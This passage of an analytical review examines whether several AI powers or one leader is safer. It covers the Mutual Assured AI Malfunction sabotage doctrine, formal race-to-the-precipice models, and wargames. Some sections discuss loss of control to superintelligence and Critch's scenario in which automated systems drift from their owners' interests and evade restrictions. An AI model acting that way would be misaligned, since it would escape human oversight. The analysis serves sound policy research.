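Other powers can also find mistakes that a leader overlooks or conceals. The British and American institutes that tested Kimi K3 did not have to rely on Moonshot's description of its model. An outside tester needs access, chips and skilled people, but not a frontier model of its own. Countries could therefore do some of this checking without becoming AI powers themselves, if the leader gave them access to its models.

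The most persuasive argument concerns politics within the leading country. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that an AI system strong enough to overpower foreign armies would give the few people who controlled it the same power over their fellow citizens. This would make a coup much easier. Soldiers sometimes refuse illegal orders, but an AI system would do so only if its developers had built it to. Someone who trusts the present American constitution to govern superintelligence is also trusting every later government and the company or agency that runs the system.

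Having several powers would reduce the risk of the whole world living under tyranny. Suppose each of three states has a 20 percent chance of falling under a tyranny that uses AI to stay in power. If one state dominates, the world has a 20 percent chance of living under such a regime. With three equally powerful states whose risks are independent, the chance that all of them fall is under 1 percent (0.2³). The real benefit would be smaller, because the surveillance tools that make tyranny easier in one state would be available in the others. Citizens of any state that fell would still suffer.

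The insurance also works only if the remaining states can defend themselves. Waltz recalls that opposing coalitions eventually stopped Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler. The coalitions needed years and enormous wars to do it. A state whose AI lead was growing by the month might not give its opponents that much time.

### The case against several powers

Adding more powers instead raises the risk if one failure is enough to harm everyone. If each developer of a dangerous system has an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk of at least one catastrophe is 10 percent with one developer, 19 percent with two and 41 percent with five (1 − 0.9⁵). Having more powers makes the world safer when those that haven't failed can protect themselves from those that have, as they might from a foreign dictatorship, but more dangerous when the least careful power can cause a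 global catastrophe, as it could by releasing an engineered virus or losing control of a superintelligence.

Rendall and colleagues call the second problem the "unilateralist's curse". They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research projects aimed at AGI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these projects never come close to building the most advanced AI, so the count exaggerates the immediate danger, but it shows that many people would try to build AGI if the means became cheap.

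In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon worries less about war between great powers than about individuals and small groups using AI to make biological, chemical or radiological weapons. Fewer AI powers would reduce this risk only if they guarded their technology. One country that published a capable enough open-weight model could spread the danger more widely than five countries that kept their models secret.

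Agreements are also harder to check among several powers. Two states have to watch only each other, but five form ten pairs that must watch each other. In the same volume, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI often work the same way and are used throughout the economy, so inspections thorough enough to detect cheating would also expose commercial and military secrets.

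Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to tell apart from civilian AI, for instance through special hardware or watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid being shut out of valuable markets. Cartels are generally easier to hold together with few members, so the proposal suits a world with a handful of AI powers better than one with dozens.

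In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a danger that could arise without a reckless developer. In his scenario, companies automate more and more of their management because those that do so grow faster than their competitors. Automated companies increasingly trade with each other in ways their human directors can no longer follow. Profits remain high, and companies that evade restrictions do better than those that accept them. The automated economy eventually uses up land, water and air that people need to live, even though no system has rebelled and nobody intended this result.

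Critch argues that replacing one company with a more responsible one would not help, because another would take the first one's place. He calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning a process that leads to the same outcome whoever takes part.

The story has a gap. If each company's AI served its owners, it should warn them long before they ran out of air, and they would have good reason to agree on limits. Critch therefore has to assume that the systems do not quite serve their owners, or that people fail to act together even when they see the danger. The second assumption is fairly plausible for rival states, which have often failed to control shared dangers. Rendall and colleagues describe a similar pressure on governments, in which states that put power first gain influence over those that do not, even if every AI system obeys its makers.

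This argument is against competition and bears only indirectly on the number of states. American companies compete fiercely with each other, so a unipolar world could fail in the way Critch describes if its one government did not restrain them. That government would at least have the legal authority to restrain them.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a way for rival states to prevent dominance without a world government or much trust. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither side can launch a nuclear attack and survive the retaliation. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

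The sabotage could start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs. If those failed, rivals could openly attack the power supply or cooling of data centres, and finally bomb the data centres themselves. Hendrycks and his co-authors think states are already in roughly this situation, because data centres are large, fragile and hard to hide. They recommend that states make the steps of escalation clear, build data centres away from cities and allow some inspection.

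MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in timing. A nuclear power threatens to punish an attack that has already happened, whereas a saboteur has to act before its rival finishes the system. That makes four demands on the saboteur:

- **Detection.** It has to notice the project early enough.
- **A threshold.** Both sides need to know which work would provoke an attack.
- **Effect.** The attack has to delay the project for long enough to matter.
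- **Restraint.** The target must not answer with a major war.

The scheme could increase the number of poles, because a state could block a leader without matching its models. Wrecking a data centre takes far less compute than equipping one. China might keep its independence despite its shortage of chips, and Russia could become a power in AI through its hackers and missiles alone. But more states would then be able to sabotage a project because they had misread it.

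Detecting a bid for dominance is probably the weakest point in the case for a multipolar order. Satellites can find a new data centre, but they cannot show whether the computers inside are serving customers or automating AI research. A crucial advance might also be a software change that needs no new building. Even if spies reported it, their government would still have to decide whether an apparently commercial project was a bid for dominance.

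Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over AI work that looked harmless. Politicians may also regard superintelligence as science fiction until very late. But Rendall and colleagues think a government might accept a risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it had clear evidence that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. A threat that becomes credible only at the last moment is a poor deterrent, and relying on it in a crisis would be dangerous.

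If covert sabotage makes a training run fail and the operators blame a software fault, they will fix the software and continue. If they suspect an attack but can't prove who did it, they may punish the wrong state or nobody, as Mueller points out in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. Open attacks would send a clearer message, but they are more likely to start a war. Katzke and Futerman add that leaders may be more willing to attack with cyber or conventional weapons because they expect the fighting to stay limited.

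Mueller lists three ways to avert such attacks. A state can harden and hide its AI facilities, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals by sharing information or technology. The first two undermine MAIM because they make sabotage less likely to work or riskier to attempt. Reassurance is more promising, but if rivals could exchange enough information to make it convincing, they would already have made some progress towards a treaty.

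### *The Manhattan Trap*

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to become the only AI power is self-defeating, though they do not argue for a particular number of powers. Like advocates of racing, they start by assuming that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this.

A rival that understood the danger would have reason to attack the leading project. The leader could avoid this only if its rivals did not see what superintelligence meant, if it could keep the work secret, or if its rivals thought they might win. But if rivals were unaware of what superintelligence meant, there would be no reason to race. Secrecy is unlikely for such a large project, and if rivals thought they might win, the race would be very close, with no time left for safety. Spying would not solve the problem either, because the leader loses its advantage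 if spies can steal the work, and rivals have more reason to attack if they cannot.

If AI could give one country a decisive advantage, people would also be more likely to lose control of it. A decisive lead requires very rapid progress, because slow progress would give others time to catch up. That pace would leave researchers less time to make their methods of control work on stronger systems. Even if they succeeded, the winning country would face the danger of a coup or dictatorship at home.

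Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma and not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. Their illustrative payoffs, arranged to fit this description, are:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10 for each | 0 for the US, 2 for China |
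| **United States races** | 2 for the US, 0 for China | 1 for each |

If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. Inspections could therefore be quite unreliable and still keep both sides out of a race.

That comforting result depends on setting the value of winning alone at 2. If a government valued it at 9, it would need to be more than 50 percent sure that its rival would hold back. At 10 or above, it would race whatever the rival did, and the game would no longer be a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman have good reasons for a low number, but a president whose advisers are confident about safety may not share them. In one of their own examples, a government accepts a 10 percent chance of losing control because it sees a 20 percent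 chance that China would otherwise build superintelligence.

The most damaging reply is that governments may find it hard to define what they would agree not to do. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be possible to distinguish from ordinary AI, and therefore possible to ban. They take this test from earlier work by Vaynman and Volpe, who reach a more pessimistic conclusion about AGI. Companies now build increasingly capable general models to sell, in the same large data centres that a superintelligence project would need. A government could join the race without deciding to, by letting its companies continue. *The Manhattan Trap* itself notes that control would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to use much less compute.

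The argument also does not apply to people who want a more modest lead. A government that expects better AI to bring growth and some military advantage, but not dominance, can reject the first assumption and keep competing. Katzke and Futerman accept that such competition need not become a race to superintelligence, but it is hard to tell when it has.

### *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*

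Rendall and colleagues argue more broadly, and with fewer assumptions, that a race exposes the United States to three risks: losing it, provoking a war, and losing control of the technology. Their argument does not assume that superintelligence would guarantee victory. Governments only need to fear that it might, since that fear could make them quick to strike in a crisis or tempt a weaker state to automate its nuclear launches.

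They also question whether there is a race to win. China's public behavior did not clearly suggest that it was trying to reach superintelligence first, and they cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the story of a race came mostly from American actors. Washington's decisions to loosen restrictions on chip sales do not look like those of a government in an all-out race either. If China is not racing, an American attempt to win could prompt it to start.

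Their preferred remedy is safety research, done jointly where possible, with the results shared either way. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so a good safety method should spread easily. This remedy would work with one AI power or with ten, so it relies less than most proposals on predicting the world order.

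In her chapter of a volume written with colleagues, Sarah Kreps sees the danger in the uncertain period before AGI, when governments misjudge each other's progress, and suggests that a faster and more open race could shorten it. Her argument partly answers the worry about war but does little to address loss of control. In the next chapter, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that competition already leads companies to neglect safety and security. Kreps's proposal also depends on openness, which competitors are most likely to give up as the stakes rise.

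A better reply is that if only careful states hold back, they merely change who builds superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues concede that algorithms will probably improve until people can build it on widely available hardware. Someone who accepts this argument may reasonably want a responsible country to keep a lead and use it for safety, as Aschenbrenner does.

The case for such a lead is strongest if the leader can slow down without being overtaken. An all-out race makes that less likely, because each side then sees time spent on safety as time given to the enemy. Shared safety methods would help careless developers only if they used them, and permissive action links are an encouraging precedent partly because they cost little and did not slow missile production. Researchers do not yet know whether controlling a superintelligence would add as little expense and delay.

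## What formal models of AI races say about more competitors

Much of the case against several AI powers rests on the idea that competition makes developers careless. Formal models make this idea precise enough to check. The modeller decides what each competitor wants, knows and can do, then works out which choices are best for each competitor given what the others choose. The results follow strictly from the assumptions, but nobody has fitted these models to data from real AI projects, so their percentages are useful for comparing cases but not as forecasts.

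### *Racing to the Precipice*

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the model that most later work starts from. A number of teams, *n*, race to build the first very powerful AI:

1. Each team draws a capability at random, with every value between 0 and *m* equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
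3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *m* is large, skill matters more relative to risk-taking, so a weak team gains little by dropping its precautions.

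Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader therefore picks the highest safety level at which the runner-up still prefers to lose:

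s = Δ / e, or 1 if Δ is larger than e.

With a lead of 0.2 over a rival whose enmity is 1, the winner accepts an 80 percent chance of disaster. If the rival's enmity is 0.4, the chance falls to 50 percent.

Extra teams matter because they tend to shrink the lead. When *n* teams draw their capabilities from an interval of length *m*, the expected gap between the best and the second best is m/(n + 1). Two teams give an expected lead of m/3 and five teams give m/6, which is half as much. As long as *m* is no larger than *e*, this also halves the winner's average safety, and the risk of disaster is

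1 − m / (e(n + 1)).

When *m* and *e* both equal 1, the risk is 67 percent for two teams, 75 percent for three and 83 percent for five.

If *m* is larger than *e*, some leaders have a bigger lead than complete safety requires, and losing part of the excess does no harm. Armstrong and colleagues therefore add (m − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / (e(n + 1)mⁿ) to the risk. With *m* at 4 and *e* at 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 23 to 45 percent. Average safety falls from 77 to 55 percent instead of halving, but every extra team still adds some risk.

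This is not always true when teams know less about each other. If they know nobody's capability, including their own, they all choose the same safety level, m/(en), or complete safety once *m* is at least *en*. If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses x/(e(n − 1) + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. The formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams and for five:

| What the teams know | Skill matters little, high enmity (m = 1, e = 1) | Skill matters a lot, lower enmity (m = 6, e = 0.5) |
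|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% → 80% | 0% → 0% |
| Only their own | 67% → 83% | 2.1% → 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 67% → 83% | 8% → 19% |

More teams generally mean more risk, but there are two exceptions. Teams that know no one's capability, including their own, can race in complete safety if skill matters enough. And when teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take risks. With more teams, the winner is less likely to be a weak one, so five teams can be safer than two.

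The bottom row probably fits the United States and China best, since public tests show roughly how far apart their models are. The fit is loose because developers keep some models for internal use and nobody knows how much work remains before superintelligence. Which column applies depends on how much time a developer would save by dropping its precautions, and nobody has measured this for frontier AI.

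In this model, the race usually becomes more dangerous when teams know more about how capable their rivals are. The teams cannot make binding promises about safety or check whether others keep them. Inspections that made such promises possible would create a situation the model does not cover. Many people recommend inspections and openness, and the result counts against publishing capability rankings more than against verifying safety.

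Enmity between teams can matter as much as the number of teams. When *m* is 1, five teams with an enmity of 0.5 face the same 67 percent risk as two teams with an enmity of 1. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust, sharing technology and merging projects.

### What the model implies about a third power

When capabilities are public, the winner's safety depends only on its lead over the runner-up, so a third country that is behind both the United States and China adds no risk. Average risk rises with the number of competitors because the model draws every competitor's capability from the same range, which gives a third entrant a two in three chance of finishing first or second. No middle power currently has odds close to that.

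The effect of a newcomer also depends on how hostile it is to the leader. Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity and mention different levels only as a possible refinement, but their reasoning extends easily to that case. The leader has to satisfy each rival's condition separately, so the strictest one sets its safety level. Suppose China is 0.4 behind the United States with an enmity of 1, which limits American safety to 0.4. A European developer only 0.1 behind, with an enmity of 0.2, would allow a safety level of 0.5. China's condition is stricter, so American safety stays at 0.4 even though the European developer is closer to the lead. If the European developer were as hostile as China, American safety would fall to 0.1.

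Under this model, a third power is therefore a concern mainly if it is both close to the frontier and hostile to the leader.

### Races in which competitors copy success

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* calculate their best choice perfectly. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whatever has earned others the most. It simulates a population of 100 developers who meet in races. Some always take precautions, some never do, and some take precautions in the first round and then do whatever their rival did in the previous one.

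Developers earn some income each round, and whoever finishes first takes a large prize. Those who take precautions pay for them and move at normal speed. Those who skip them move *v* times as fast, but with probability *r* they suffer a setback and lose everything they have earned.

If the prize is close and far larger than the income along the way, two conditions decide the outcome. Developers as a group earn more by all being careful when

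r > 1 − 1/v.

But in two-player races careful strategies spread through the population only when

r > 1 − 1/(3v).

The 3 is the ratio of what the two strategies earn. A careless developer wins the whole prize against a careful opponent and half of it against a careless one, for a total of 1.5 prizes. A careful developer wins half the prize against another careful one and nothing against a careless one, for a total of 0.5. If carelessness makes development 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, developers would be better off if they were all careful, but imitation leads them all to be careless.

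For races with *N* players, Han and colleagues replace the 3 with N(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N), which is 5.5 for three players and 11.4 for five. The upper threshold therefore rises from 78 percent with two players to 88 percent with three and 94 percent with five, while the lower threshold stays at 33 percent. A third competitor adds about ten percentage points to the range of risks at which developers end up in a race that hurts them all. A larger group is more likely to contain at least one careless player, who then wins.

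This is the most direct formal result on adding a third competitor, and it agrees with *Racing to the Precipice* even though the players reason quite differently. It applies better to companies releasing a series of products than to states racing for superintelligence, because strategies need many races to spread by imitation, and three governments in a single race would have no earlier winners to copy.

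The disasters in the model are also mild. A careless developer loses its earnings, and in one extension its rivals lose theirs too, but nobody outside the race suffers. The finding that, below 33 percent, carelessness is best for the group depends on disasters being this mild, so it would be a bad guide to a technology that might kill bystanders.

If the prize is a long way off, steady income matters more than speed, and careful strategies usually do well. Han and colleagues find that strict monitoring can then hold back risk-taking that would have benefited the developers as a group. Adding developers still widens the gap between the strategies that spread and those that are best for the group, but in this case the strategies that spread can be too cautious.

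Who competes with whom also matters. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, placed the same game on networks. The results hardly changed when every player had the same number of rivals, but careless behaviour became much rarer when a few players had many rivals and most had few. Real AI competition is similarly uneven, so a world with two giants and many small developers might be safer than one would expect from the number of competitors alone. But these networks had between 100 and 1,024 players, so it is doubtful that the result applies to a handful of states.

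### The "suicide region"

The fear of a shared catastrophe might be expected to restrain everyone. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it need not. Two players can each deploy AGI. With probability *p* the system is safe and gives the one who deployed it a prize worth *V*. Otherwise both players suffer a loss *D*. Deploying costs *I*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

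- for the one who deploys first, pV − (1 − p)D − I
- for the other, −(1 − p)D

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Leading is better whenever *V* is above I/p, however severe the catastrophe. But deployment has a positive expected payoff only if *V* is above (I + (1 − p)D)/p. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

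With a safety probability of 80 percent, a cost of 1 and a catastrophe of 20, the region runs from 1.25 to 6.25. Doubling the catastrophe to 40 moves the upper end to 11.25. A greater danger therefore makes the region larger but doesn't change the point at which players start to race.

The cancellation requires both players to be equally safe. If a government believes its own system is safer than its rival's, a larger catastrophe gives it more reason to deploy first. In the example, a government that gives itself an 80 percent chance of success and its rival 70 percent would deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing.

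The most doubtful step is the comparison between leading and following, because it leaves out the possibility that both players wait. With a prize of 4 in the example above, the first to deploy expects −1.8 and the other −4, but both would get 0 if neither deployed. On these payoffs, racing is the best choice only for a player who expects its rival to race, which makes the suicide region a trust dilemma of the kind Katzke and Futerman describe. Tan defends the narrower comparison by assuming that the race is already under way and that the rival will keep accelerating. That may be realistic, but a treaty would try to change much of what Tan assumes.

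Sharing the prize would also help. If the second player were guaranteed about 44 percent of it in this example, neither would deploy before deployment was worthwhile for the two together. Tan also considers making whoever deploys an uncertified system forfeit a deposit. The deposit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe, which he accepts is impossible for the worst cases.

### When self-interest favours a pause

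Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also model two players in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, but reach a more hopeful conclusion. Each state either races, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system completely safe. Racing improves a state's chance of winning against a rival that pauses. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If there is a catastrophe, both states lose *C*.

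A state will keep to a mutual pause if

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1.

Here *q* is the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and σ measures how uncertain the race's outcome is. In this formula, *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1), the threshold is about 1.6, so they can sustain a pause if they think a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad for them as victory would be good. Reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7, or doubling σ, lowers the threshold to about 0.8.

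Passing the threshold doesn't guarantee a pause. Until *C* reaches about 8.9, each of the two states would still race if it expected the other to, so a pause requires them to trust each other. The state that is behind also needs a higher *C* than the leader before it will stop, because racing is its best chance of catching up, so for some values of *C* only the leader pauses.

Roussel and colleagues reach a different result from Tan mainly because a state in their model can reduce the risk by pausing. There is no catastrophe if a state pauses and still wins, or if both states pause. In Tan's basic model, the risk is the same whoever deploys, so a player who stands aside makes nobody safer.

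In the hopeful model, a pause always produces a perfectly safe superintelligence, and the state that paused may still be the one to build it. A real pause might leave the control problem unsolved or lead to no superintelligence at all, and governments might find either outcome less attractive.

Both models have only two players, so they cannot show what a third pole would do. Tan expects the cancellation to hold for any number of players, since all of them would share the catastrophe, but he does not work out that case. Even if he is right, a third player might still enlarge the suicide region. If the winner took everything, adding a third player would not change either limit of the region. If the losers divided a fixed part of the prize, each loser would get less, which would give players more reason to deploy first.

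Roussel and colleagues expect more players to make a moratorium harder, but they base this on *Racing to the Precipice*, so it is not independent support for that paper's result. A third state that kept racing could plausibly ruin a pause between the first two, or it could be too far behind to matter. Someone would have to build a three-player model to find out when each happens.

### What the models leave out

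Some of the omissions, most simply alliances, could reverse the finding that more competitors add danger. Armstrong and colleagues recommend mergers because fewer teams usually means a larger lead. But merging states would also pool their chips and researchers, so which states merge can matter more than how many competitors remain. Suppose three states have capabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 and an enmity of 1, so that the leader is 0.4 ahead and the risk is 60 percent. If the second and third combine to reach 0.8, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90 percent, even though there is one fewer competitor. If the third joins the leader instead, the lead grows to 0.7 and the risk falls to 30 percent.

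Extra competitors could be an advantage if firms can bargain. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge to the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, in which every firm promises to give some or all of the prize to good causes if it wins. If the winner gives everything away, winning is worth no more than losing, so no firm has a reason to cut safety. Firms gain more from the pledge when the race is more dangerous. With *m* at 2 and enmity at 0.5, each of two firms would sign if it considered giving the prize away less than 42 percent as bad as a disaster. With five firms, the limit rises to 67 percent.

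But this pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, and each additional competitor is one more that might refuse. Bova and colleagues also acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to escape the courts. States would face that problem from the start because they have no court above them.

Spying could raise or lower the risk. Stolen research narrows the leader's lead and reveals how capable the leader is, and both usually add risk in *Racing to the Precipice*. But if rivals could also steal the finished system within months, coming second would matter less, which would lower enmity and therefore the pressure to skip precautions.

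Of the factors these models leave out, sabotage is the most likely to reverse their result. A trailing player in the models can overtake the leader or accept defeat, but it cannot stop a reckless project. If it could, as under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, each additional power might be another check on the leader. Each might also make war more likely, and none of the models includes war as a disaster.

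The models don't count tyranny as a harm either. If a dictatorship wins the race in *Racing to the Precipice* and its AI works as intended, the result is a success, and its rivals' dislike of that result appears only as enmity. Someone who wants several AI powers to guard against a single tyrant could accept every calculation above and still think that protection worth some extra risk of an accident.

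## Simulation games, scenarios and opinion surveys

Formal models of AI races leave out spying, sabotage and broken promises, but people playing a simulation game can try all three, and their choices show which pressures they respond to. A government can use a written scenario to check how a plan would fare in a particular future, and an opinion survey to learn whose leadership the public would accept. None of these methods gives the probability of an outcome, because designers choose a game's rules, writers choose a scenario's events, and survey respondents have no special knowledge of how AI will develop.

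### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game about an AI race. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Facilitators describe the situation and decide what follows from each team's choices, so results depend on their judgement as well as written rules. In 2024 a group that included the game's facilitators published an analysis of 43 games played over four years.

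Teams repeatedly tried to steal each other's model weights. Good outcomes generally required rivals to coordinate, but their agreements were often fragile.

The thefts are relevant to how long a lead lasts, but stealing carries little risk in a game because no player faces prison or a war. The facilitators also decide whether a theft succeeds. The games are therefore decent evidence that a trailing state would be tempted to steal, but poor evidence about whether it would succeed and escape punishment.

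The finding about coordination is harder to interpret. If the designers already believe that racing leads to disaster, their rules and rulings will probably punish teams that race, so coordination will succeed partly because of the game's design. The 43 games are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they share a design and the analysis relies on the facilitators' own experience. The game also has only two competing governments, so it can't show whether a third would make an agreement easier or harder to keep. A stronger test would randomly assign groups to versions with two, three or four rival states and use facilitators who don't know what the researchers expect.

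### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND has run a larger series of shorter exercises. Girven counts 52 two-hour runs, each using one of nine crisis scenarios about AGI. The runs total more than 1,400 player-hours, an average of about 13 players per run.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario, "Two Moonshots". The players advise the American president, and someone playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion. They first learn from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has approved a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announces that it has passed a performance threshold it regards as AGI, and asks for direct government support.

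Players given the same reports reached opposite conclusions. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or obstruct China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. The players also disagreed about whether the first country to build AGI would keep a lasting advantage. Those who believed this favoured more aggressive responses, even if the government had to bypass its normal procedures.

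This is useful evidence about the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. In their model, whether a government holds back depends on how much it values winning alone, and the RAND players could not agree on that value. The players also had no good way to tell whether China's timetable was realistic or whether the company's system qualified as AGI, so they wanted the government to be able to check technical claims for itself. A president in the same position might choose between racing and negotiating based on the claims of a company that was asking for money.

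Nobody in these sessions advises Beijing, so they show how Americans might react to a Chinese programme but not how China would respond to the American reaction. An American decision to accelerate may look much better when a two-hour session ends before China responds.

Officials from a middle power see the problem differently because they cannot win the race themselves. *AI National Security Scenarios*, which came out of a 2026 workshop with Canadian officials, identifies three dangers: war between AI superpowers, global tyranny under one unconstrained actor, and loss of control to a rogue superintelligence. It concludes that managing them will probably require cooperation between rival AI powers. Intelligence Rising supports the same conclusion, but the agreement is weak evidence if the organisers of both exercises started from similar ideas about AI risk.

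Games also provide material for written scenarios. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the arrival of superintelligence, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then wrote a more hopeful ending from roughly the same premises. Since both endings were plausible enough to write, a reader cannot tell from the premises alone which to expect.

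### Carnegie's four worlds

Most scenarios follow Washington and Beijing. Carnegie's *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* instead asks what other countries should do. Winter-Levy and his co-authors think the choice should depend on how fast the frontier advances and how large the frontier premium is. Combining these two variables gives four possible worlds.

| World | Progress at the frontier | Frontier premium |
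|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small |
| Tiered Access | Slower | Large |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slower | Small |

In **Chokepoint World**, the future that believers in AGI expect, one company or a small group builds systems that others cannot copy. Huge amounts of compute bring dramatic gains, developers learn to block distillation and protect their research, and American export controls help preserve the lead in chips. The gap between American and Chinese models grows quickly. As models gain military and hacking abilities well beyond today's, American security agencies press for tighter limits on who may use them. Allied governments may negotiate some access for their own agencies, but the public gets very little. Winter-Levy and his co-authors think the best option for some middle powers is to hold a position in the supply chain that makes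 Washington reluctant to cut them off.

In **Transform or Die**, powerful AI improves quickly but cheap versions follow close behind. A country's competitors and enemies then have access too, so the main problem shifts from getting access to changing its companies, public services and armed forces quickly enough. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) makes a case for middle powers concentrating on this kind of change at home instead of racing to build models. It predicts that AI will upset every country's industrial strategy and perhaps the balance between attack and defence, so even a country with free access to good models could be worse off if it adapted late.

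**Tiered Access** combines slower progress with a large premium. The best models are worth having and their owners can ration them, but customers have time to negotiate. Forethought suggests three ways for a middle power to secure access. It can host secure data centres for an AI company in return for guaranteed use of the company's models, adopt the models so widely that the company would lose a lot of revenue by cutting it off, or buy shares in the company. Forethought thinks data centres abroad would also strengthen AI companies in disputes with their own government.

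Another option is to side openly with one superpower. Chatham House points out that this gives a country advanced technology quickly without the cost of developing it, and may be the most sensible choice for a state with serious security threats and few engineers. But the country has few options if the superpower's priorities change, and it may have to accept standards that its own citizens dislike.

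**Adopt for Advantage** is the mildest of the four. Progress is slower, and a cheap model can do most of what the best one can. A middle power gains most by getting AI into ordinary use, through training, better data and changes to how firms work. It would have little reason to spend billions on a national frontier model.

### The Netherlands in each world

The Netherlands has ASML, with its near-monopoly on lithography machines, but no frontier AI developer. In Chokepoint World, the Dutch government could make deliveries of new machines conditional on continued access to American models. The threat has limits, because Washington could retaliate by withholding the American parts in ASML's machines, and machines already installed would keep making chips for some time. The Dutch government would probably do better to negotiate an agreement before a crisis, together with other European countries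 whose companies supply ASML.

In Transform or Die, ASML would still earn money from the demand for chips, but it would not help a Dutch hospital or port reorganise its work. The government would need to spend money on that reorganisation and on defending networks against attackers with equally good models.

Tiered Access would make ASML useful again. The Netherlands could ask for a place in the highest tier and back the request with data-centre contracts like those Forethought recommends. A contract with a company would still offer only weak protection against an order from its government, as customers learned when Washington briefly withdrew models in June 2026.

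In Adopt for Advantage, ASML would be a valuable business, but the Dutch would rarely need to use it as leverage. Helping small firms use open models would do more for the economy.

The chokepoint is therefore useful in all four worlds, though for different reasons. Winter-Levy and his co-authors likewise call supply-chain leverage valuable in almost every future, and most valuable where AI endangers middle powers most. They also advise governments to keep their options open, gather information and insure against the worst cases. The Netherlands already has its chokepoint, but a country without one would have to build it. The Carnegie article cites two successful bets, Taiwan's on semiconductors in the early 1980s and China's on electric vehicles in the 2010s, but these don't show how many similar bets failed.

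A government that has to choose between building leverage and spreading AI through its economy also needs some idea of how likely each world is. Suppose that leverage is worth 10 in Chokepoint World and 2 elsewhere, while adoption is worth 4 everywhere. If Chokepoint World has probability *p*, leverage is the better investment when

10p + 2(1 − p) > 4,

which means when *p* is above 25 percent. If fast progress and a large premium were each as likely as not, and unrelated, *p* would be exactly 25 percent and the government could toss a coin. Winter-Levy and his co-authors note, however, that the variables are not fully independent, because scaling up compute may produce both fast progress and a lead for one country. If fast progress made a large premium 80 percent likely, *p* would be 40 percent and leverage would clearly be better. All these numbers are invented, but they show why four equal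 boxes on a chart should not be read as four equal chances.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* sets out five core scenarios, each with two endings. It also uses the speed of progress as a variable, but pairs it with whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop advanced AI. This second variable is more directly relevant to a study of multipolarity, but Carnegie's second variable is probably more useful for a country that builds no models, because several competing developers offer it little protection if all of them are American and their models are far better than the alternatives.

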